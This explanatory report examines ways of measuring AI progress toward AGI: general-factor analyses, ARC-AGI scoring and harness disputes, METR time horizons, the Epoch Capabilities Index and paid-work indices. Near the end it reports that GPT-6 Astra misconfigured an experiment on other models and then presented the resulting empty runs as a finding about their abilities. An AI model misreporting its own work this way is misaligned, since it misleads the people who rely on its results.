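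The right rule for combining scores depends on whether one ability can replace another, which varies with the task. A system that runs an office for a year has to remember what happened last month, and excellent mathematics won't make up for a poor memory, but a system that summarizes a report doesn't need that kind of memory. This is a good reason to publish profiles of separate scores, so that users can apply whichever rule fits their purpose.

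### Is there a general factor in AI models?

A single score makes more sense if the abilities it combines tend to go together, as they do in people. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, which psychologists call *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that this factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Different batteries produce nearly the same factor, with correlations above 0.95.

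The share of variation shows how much a single ranking captures. If five tests were unrelated, each would account for a fifth of the total, so the largest factor would have a share of 20%. If every pair of tests correlated at r, the share would be

(1 + 4r) / 5,

which is 60% when r is 0.5 and 100% when r is 1.

Several researchers have repeated the analysis with AI models in place of people. In an early study (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac gave the largest factor a share of about 66%, based on 591 models and 12 tests. Krakauer got 90%, but from only 19 models and five tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a general factor across 156 models and ten tests.

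Abilities therefore seem to correlate at least as strongly in language models as in people, but the reasons may be different. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer language models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the largest factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. That is still high, but models also share much of their training data, and companies try to improve on the same well-known tests.

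Model size is another common cause. Kearns analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. The factor was no longer necessary in a statistical model that treated size separately, and this model predicted scores on unseen tests better than a method based on scaling laws. Larger models may still be better at a wide range of tasks, but the factor then results from how developers have scaled their models, and another way of building AI might not produce it. Size probably explains less in recent models, since reasoning training can improve a model without making it larger.

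Krakauer found signs that the factor is weakening. On four tests, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. However, the second figure comes from only four models, and even unrelated scores can produce a large factor in such a small sample. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

Even a strong general factor wouldn't show how close models are to AGI. Factor analysis depends on differences between systems, so it can't detect an ability that they all lack. If every model scores zero on long-term memory storage, that test doesn't correlate with anything, and leaving it out makes the factor look no weaker. Krakauer also turns the factor into a scale, with the weakest of the 19 models in the sample at 0 and the strongest at 100. GPT-4 scores 58 on this scale but 27% on the AGI score,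 where 100% represents a well-educated adult.

### Whether human tests work for other minds

In the discussion after Goertzel and Wigmore's post, Tim Tyler claimed that researchers had already solved the problem of testing intelligence. Goertzel disagreed, saying that they could test certain forms of *human* intelligence fairly well, but that the tests made little sense for systems with very different architectures. An IQ score predicts useful abilities in people, but nobody had shown that it would do so in other minds.

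Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which partly answers this objection, at least for these models. But most of these tests are also AI benchmarks, so the correlations don't show that scores predict models' performance at work in the way that *g* predicts people's.

Haznitrama and colleagues provide evidence for Goertzel's view. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to measure particular abilities and gave them to ten models and small groups of people. In the spatial memory test, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen any unnecessarily. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the hard version with images. When the researchers added a text description to the images, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63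 to 0.99.

People had trouble remembering where they had looked, while models had trouble using visible information. The same low score would therefore indicate forgetfulness in a person and perhaps poor vision in a model. People and models also differed on Raven's matrices, a well-known test of abstract reasoning. People got about 81% right with pictures and 44% with a text version, while models generally did better with text. If a battery used only one format, the choice of format could reverse the ranking of people and models.

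The tests still have some use for machines, because a model that fails the picture version will probably have trouble with other tasks that involve similar pictures. But the examiner has to vary the format to check whether the test measures the ability it is named after, as Burnell and colleagues also recommend.

In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) argues that psychological-style batteries are better than single-task tests by every criterion considered, including validity, objectivity and practicality. Like Wallace, McPherson thinks that success at a single task reveals little about other tasks. This is a good argument against relying on the coffee test but a less convincing reply to Goertzel, because McPherson assumes that battery scores will correlate with performance on future tests. McPherson also suggests using mathematical tasks to avoid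 favouring one kind of mind, but this would sacrifice much of the breadth that makes a battery useful.

The AGI score also leaves a difference between people and machines unresolved. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the score's clear standard of comparison but points out that the definition doesn't state whether performing a task when prompted is enough. A model might plan a trip perfectly when asked but never notice that a situation calls for a plan.

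### Whether a human-based battery contains a theory of architecture

The categories in these batteries come from research on people, although the batteries are supposed to be neutral between architectures. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups tests because people's scores on them rise and fall together. Models' scores may form different groups. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that school-level arithmetic problems grouped with short programming tasks, while competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science questions. The AGI score treats all mathematics as one ability. Krakauer's sample was only 19 models, but if the pattern holds, the human categories aren't the natural ones for language models.

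Speed accounts for a tenth of the AGI score, so moving a model to faster computers could raise its score without changing what it knows or can work out. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed but don't count it as a faculty, partly because it depends on hardware and networks.

Memory is the clearest case where test designers disagree about whether the mechanism matters. An assistant might save notes on every conversation in a file and search the file when someone asks a question. If it reliably remembers a grocery list from the day before, Burnell and colleagues would give it credit, because they test the whole system and ignore the mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, call heavy reliance on search tools or very long inputs "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. They suggest that proper long-term memory might involve a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters.

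That sounds like a preference for a particular design, but they also give a behavioural reason. These workarounds become inefficient and break down on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. If so, an examiner can find the weakness with a longer test, without looking inside the system. If the assistant still performs well after six months, it matters little that its memory is stored in a file.

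Burnell and colleagues sometimes take the mechanism into account too. Their definition of reasoning normally excludes automatic pattern matching. A system that solved every logic problem correctly by matching patterns should get full marks for reasoning if judged by what it does, but under this definition it might not be reasoning. They also list generating internal thoughts as an ability, while accepting that thoughts may be impossible to evaluate.

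These batteries contain a theory, though a much looser one than ACT-R's or NARS's. They specify which functions a general intelligence should have and mostly leave open which parts perform them. This is the function conception of AI in Wang's scheme, and its main difficulty is that researchers don't agree on which functions belong on the list. For example, Burnell and colleagues treat metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties, but neither is among the ten abilities in the AGI score, which instead has separate scores for mathematics and hearing.

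Researchers could test the lists by measuring the ability profiles of many systems with different designs, then giving the systems unfamiliar work and seeing which abilities predicted success. If leaving out speed made the predictions no worse, giving speed a tenth of the score would be hard to justify. If a list predicted success well for language models but poorly for a system like NARS, it would be a measure for only one family of designs.

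## Can a test of learning efficiency work for any architecture?

Task batteries mostly measure what a system can already do, so a developer can raise the score by building in more knowledge or training on more examples. François Chollet wanted a measure that wouldn't reward this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for the same time, the one that plays better afterwards is more intelligent by this definition.

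### The formula

Chollet attributes intelligence to a learner and skill to the "skill program" that the learner produces by studying a task. The skill program is a frozen version of what the learner can do at that task. For example, when a neural network is trained to play a game, the training algorithm is part of the learner, and the trained network is the skill program.

Each task contributes roughly

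value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The full formula averages this over the different ways training might go, and then over all the tasks in the chosen range.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Value | How much the examiner cares about the task |
| Skill | The level of performance that counts as solving it |
| Generalisation difficulty | The share of the solution still missing after combining what the system started with and the simplest program that fits the training examples |
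| Priors | The share of the solution already in the system at the start |
| Experience | The relevant new information the system receives while learning, relative to the size of the solution |

Chollet illustrates generalisation with points on a line. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this fails if the test point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A system that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. If the simplest rule that fits the examples also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

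A robot that needs less experience to learn a task scores higher. Suppose two robots learn a task with a difficulty of 0.4, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.7. Leaving out value and skill, which are the same for both, the first scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. A developer can't raise a robot's score by programming in the solution, because that increases the priors and reduces the difficulty.

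### Why nobody can calculate it

Difficulty, priors and experience all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, a program length that is also used in Legg and Hutter's measure and cannot be computed. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no program can even approximate this length to within a fixed error.

The choice of programming language can distort this measure too. Suppose a task's difficulty is 1/100 in one language. In another, both programs in the ratio might be a million bits longer, making the difficulty 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest. A carefully chosen language would help in principle, but Gurevich thinks the mathematics is more useful as inspiration for Chollet's approach than as its foundation.

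In practice, a language model's priors are hard to calculate, because an examiner would need to know how much of each solution the model had picked up from trillions of tokens of training data. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He also writes that developers shouldn't use such a test on systems that know much more than the test assumes. That rule would arguably exclude every large language model, although the best-known scores on his own test come from these models.

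### Three versions of ARC

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to control for prior knowledge without calculating it. The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is what psychologists call core knowledge, which humans have from birth or acquire very early. Core knowledge includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some of them pursue goals, and that things can be counted, compared and arranged in space. The puzzles use no words and require no facts learned in school.

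In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The test-taker sees a few pairs of before-and-after grids and has to construct the "after" grid for a new case, with every cell correct.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the later versions differ. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and an annual contest.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
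|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Grids of up to 30 × 30 cells in 10 colours | The same | Games on a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours |
| Information given | A few solved examples | The same | No instructions and no stated goal |
| Main demand | Find a rule | Combine several rules or steps | Explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes for a successful game |
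| Score | Share of puzzles solved | The same | Number of actions compared with people |

The third version has 25 public games and 110 private ones. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that solved both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. For example, if each game needs 100 lines of code and one 90-line program solves both, the games are too similar. This check is a rough version of the measure of task diversity that Laird and colleagues found missing in 2008.

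### Different designs on the same puzzles

Unlike training loss, ARC can be used to score almost any design. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize reports that a neural network with only 7 million parameters scored about 45% on the first version of ARC and 8% on the second. CompressARC, which trains on one puzzle at a time and uses no other data, scored 20 to 34% on the first version and 4% on the second. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a purely symbolic program that scored 13.33% on the second version's public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

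These scores compare skill at the puzzles, but they don't rank the designs by Chollet's definition, because the designs started with different knowledge. Case and Danger gave their program pattern-matchers for core knowledge, while CompressARC had no earlier training. If CompressARC had much smaller priors, its 4% could reflect more efficient learning than the symbolic program's 13%, but the test can't adjust for that difference.

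Wang has a different objection, that ARC is too visual and problem-specific for NARS. Language models can take the test without vision because they receive the grids as text. The format also doesn't seem to be what held back the leading models in early 2026, since they could solve some of the games once researchers had given them the right strategy. But the puzzles still favour a system that easily notices shapes, symmetry and contact. A blind mathematician working from a list of 4,096 coloured cells would probably struggle with a game that most sighted people find simple, and nobody would conclude that the mathematician lacked general intelligence.

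Chollet accepts part of this. He says a system with less core knowledge than a person is at a disadvantage on the test, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. In his view, human tasks are the only range researchers can currently assess meaningfully. So the test takes no account of how a system works, but it assumes the system starts with roughly human ideas about space and objects. A low score for NARS would therefore be weak evidence of how well it learns. A high score would be stronger evidence, provided its developers hadn't built in the solutions.

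### How version 3 scores a level

ARC-AGI-3 measures experience by counting actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. A system that tries everything will use far more actions than one that quickly works out the rules. The score for a level is

(human baseline / system's actions)².

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions:

| System's actions | Efficiency | Score for the level |
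|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |

The examiners stop the attempt at 100 actions, five times the baseline. A system that beats the baseline gets a little extra credit. The paper gives the maximum as 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, making it 132%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on the first four levels and fails the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. One that completes just the first level, using three times as many actions as people, scores (1/3)² × 1/15, or about 0.7%. A system could therefore finish the easy first level of every game, then get stuck, and score below 1%.

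For the human comparison, ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

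This scoring counts only moves, so a system can reason for an hour or run a thousand simulations between them without penalty. The score also doesn't reflect what the system learned before the test. Chollet's formula adds priors and experience, but the action count measures only the experience gained in the game itself.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. The other leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with its provider's memory features.

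ARC Prize had expected AI to keep taking more actions than people, even after it could finish the games. Using the memory features, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands how a game works usually completes it about as efficiently as a person.

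The success wasn't universal. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar gap in July, after scoring 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 evidently tested something that ARC-AGI-2 didn't, at least under the conditions in which these models took it.

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. Contestants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

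One contest system shows how much preparation can go into such a score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model. The model tests hypotheses about each game in short bursts of actions, then saves the confirmed rules and useful scripts in files. The system reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many design and training choices rather than any single component. A funder couldn't tell from the score how much of the success came from the model and how much from Frieder's work.

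### One model with two scores

Astra's two scores raise the same question. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long for the model's input.

The difference had become controversial in July, when OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The model had solved long-standing mathematical problems and finished a Pokémon game, so a score of 7.8% on simple puzzle games seemed odd. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. Turning on two memory settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

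People who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. If they had lost every thought after each move and kept only brief notes, many would have done badly too. This is a good reason to count the memory features as part of the system, and it supports Burnell and colleagues' decision to test whole systems.

Still, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should solve the games with the standard harness, since the harness provides all the necessary information and the model only has to decide what to write down. Keeping good notes is an ability, and by this measure Astra was weaker at it than its 99.9% score suggests. But the preserved reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Even with Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", the score was 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter, so the handling of long histories probably matters too.

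The choice of harness can also change which company is ahead. The first column below comes from Faisal, and the second comes from ARC Prize's table, which omits the harness but appears to list each model's best result.

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

The drawback of testing whole systems is that the software around a model, called a harness, may contain the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. By July 2026, several custom systems on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had scored between 99% and 100% on the public games,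 while no model had officially passed 31% on the private ones. Giving people the same tools, as Burnell and colleagues suggest, wouldn't help here, because the advantage comes from what the developers knew about the games.

In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allowed general-purpose settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

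This seems like the right distinction. A memory feature that also helps a model write software or plan a trip is part of its general ability, while a routine for tracking coloured blocks is not. But to apply the rule, an examiner has to find out what the software does and why its developers built it. So even a test that is neutral about how a system works inside depends on a judgement about what counts as part of the system.

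### What a perfect score leaves open

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's success. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most take people only a few minutes. A system could win all of them and still be unable to learn a job over six months or decide which problem was worth working on. The foundation's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can learn, and the 135 games test only a small part of that.

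It's also unclear that Astra learns more efficiently than people, even at these games. Astra needed less experience inside each game, but it had far more training beforehand. Outsiders can't check whether that training included many similar games. If it did, Chollet's formula would count much of what Astra learned from them as priors and give it less credit for its quick success.

Developers can prepare a model for ARC by generating millions of similar puzzles, checking the answers automatically and training on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, in which green is 3, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. For the third version, the designers made the private games quite different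 from the public ones, which reduces the benefit of practice but doesn't eliminate it.

Even so, Astra's result is good evidence of progress. In April, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper described reasoning models as limited to fields where they had enough knowledge and exact feedback on their answers. Five months later, one of them could enter a private game without instructions, work out the goal and reach it in fewer moves than most people who finished.

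How much progress this represents depends on whether the games predict success elsewhere. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark should establish this by comparing scores with performance on a range of real tasks. The paper's case for the series is instead historical. Ordinary language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI's o3 then reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power, just before reasoning models became widely useful. That is an impressive signal, but it is one event, and GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July shows the signal can also be misleading.

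### Replacing the test after each success

The foundation says the ARC series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. It calls this gap a moving target and releases a new version when AI catches up with the old one. After o3's success on the first version, scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize reported that the best verified commercial model had reached 37.6% on it by December 2025. By the following July, the best score was above 90%.

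Scores on different versions of the test can't be read as distances from AGI on one scale. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% on the first version, 92.5% on the second and 7.78% on the third, but one model can't be 2.5%, 7.5% and 92% short of AGI at the same time. Scores on a new version start low because its designers look for tasks that are easy for people but hard for current AI. The low scores show that such tasks still exist, but not how many there are or how long AI will take to master them.

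How long each version lasts might be more informative. Top scores took about five years to approach 90% on the first version, 16 months to pass 90% on the second and about six months to pass it on the third. This fits the idea that AI is learning new kinds of task faster. It could also mean that companies put more effort into a famous test, or that the third version happened to be close to what they were already training models to do. With only three versions, it's hard to separate these explanations.

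The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, which is closer to the ability that Deutsch considers essential. If models do badly at first, critics can say that invention was the missing part all along, and if models then succeed, the designers can look for another gap. The series is a useful list of abilities that AI lacked and then gained, but no one knows how long the list will get.

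ARC Prize could measure the gap between people and AI more directly by regularly sampling new tasks. It tested 414 candidate games on people while preparing ARC-AGI-3. It could produce a similar batch every year, select the games that people could learn, without considering AI's results, and record the share that the best model failed. A fall from 90% to 20% would show that the gap had narrowed for games of that kind. Other groups could do the same with practical skills, such as using unfamiliar software or repairing a machine. If designers with very different ideas could no longer find anything that ordinary people learned more efficiently than AI, that would be much stronger evidence of AGI than a perfect score on any one version of ARC-AGI.

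## Do task lengths, capability indices and paid work give a common scale?

Percentages from different versions of ARC-AGI are not comparable, so the results from 2020 to 2026 do not form a single trend. A lasting scale needs units that keep their meaning as models improve. Researchers have tried the hours a task takes a person, points on a statistical scale that combines many tests, and the share of paid projects that AI can complete.

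### Measuring ability in human hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced this method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon refers to human working time, so a model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

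METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

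P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. The odds of success are (h/t)^k, so h^k = 4 and (h/16)^k = 1/4. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 16^k = 16, so k is 1 and h is 4 hours.

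| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

The model has a four-hour horizon although it never attempted a four-hour task. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is one hour here. If the curve were flatter, with k = 0.5, the 50% horizon could still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

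In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

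Hours are easy to understand and have a true zero. But they measure human labour, and equal changes in human time may not be equal changes in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

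There is also no task length at which a system becomes an AGI. Someone could choose a working month of about 167 hours or a working year of 2,000 as the threshold. On a linear scale, a 27-hour horizon is 16% of the way to the month and about 1% of the way to the year, but on a logarithmic scale that starts at one minute, the figures are 80% and 63%.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast was much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task in a set, there are too few failures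 to estimate precisely the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

More long tasks would help. METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. But one attempt by a person at a 27-hour task takes more than three working days. Cotra notes that METR has more often had to guess the human times for its longest tasks.

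With so little data at the top, statistical choices matter more. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, noted that METR treats each human time as exact even when only a few people tried the task. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could really be about 4 hours or 23. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

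The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which makes sense because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 doesn't change how fast the horizons grow. An error that increased with task length would change the growth rate. For example, if METR happened to give its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. For now, the time horizon is better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how capable they are.

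Many important tasks also have no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings are ordinal, and nobody knows how to convert a step between them into hours.

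The newest models may not have a time-horizon estimate. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it relied mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. That judgment is informative, but it's an expert opinion and doesn't place the model on the time-horizon scale.

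### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoids human times altogether. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's current version into one score. It uses item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. As Ho and colleagues set it out, the predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

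score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the model should score 50%.

The formula links models that were tested on different benchmarks. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model P was tested only on the easy benchmark and model Q only on the hard one, and both scored 73%. Model R was tested on both, scoring 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one.

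R's 88% means that its capability is 2. Its 27% means that the hard benchmark's difficulty is 1 higher than that, or 3. P's capability is therefore 1 and Q's is 4. Without R's scores, nobody could have told that Q's 73% was the better result. Epoch estimates all these values together from many models. The scale can continue upward when models reach full marks on the older benchmarks.

The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 1,000 to both wouldn't change any prediction. Multiplying both by 10 and dividing α by 10 wouldn't either. Someone therefore has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a medium-effort version of GPT-5 at 150, but 0 and 100 would have worked just as well.

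Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. The percentage difference between them is meaningless because it depends on the choice of scale. It is about 1% on this scale but would be 6% on the alternative scale, where the scores would be 180 and 170. The index could support a claim that one improvement was twice as large as another only if the logistic curve is the right one, because a differently shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

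The ranking also depends on the choice of benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmarks alone, Astra scores 170, a record when Lee wrote. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, that version's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

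Different tasks are hard for people and for models, which makes it difficult to add an AGI point by the obvious method of giving people the same benchmarks and finding their place on the scale. In spring 2026 people could solve games on which the best models scored below 1%, while the same models could answer graduate-level questions in many sciences that most adults couldn't. No single value of C would predict a typical adult's results on both the games and the questions.

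### Paid projects

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests that possibility more directly by using paid work. It contains 240 real freelance projects worth a combined $144,000. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers, and that human graders compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

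| When | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early to mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort | 41.3% | 99 |

The 15.8% comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, although The Decoder reports 16.1% for the same model. Anthropic published the 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, along with scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the increase is due to better software around the models, since the Center for AI Safety used a stronger harness for the models it tested in mid-2026 than it had before.

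The index resembles Nilsson's proposal to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. The index has a true zero and a natural maximum, but 100% would mean only that AI could do these 240 projects, which come from freelance work on computers and leave out nursing, plumbing and running a company. It also gives small and large projects equal weight. The average project was worth $600. If the 99 that Fable 5.2 completed averaged $200, they would account for only 14% of the projects' total value.

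### Epoch's test on its own work

The Epoch Automation Reports test whether a model could take over tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round of tests with six leading models and five kinds of task. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Staff graded the results with the checklist they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

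Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier items on the checklist. The researchers would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart crowded with information, while a human designer produced a simple one.

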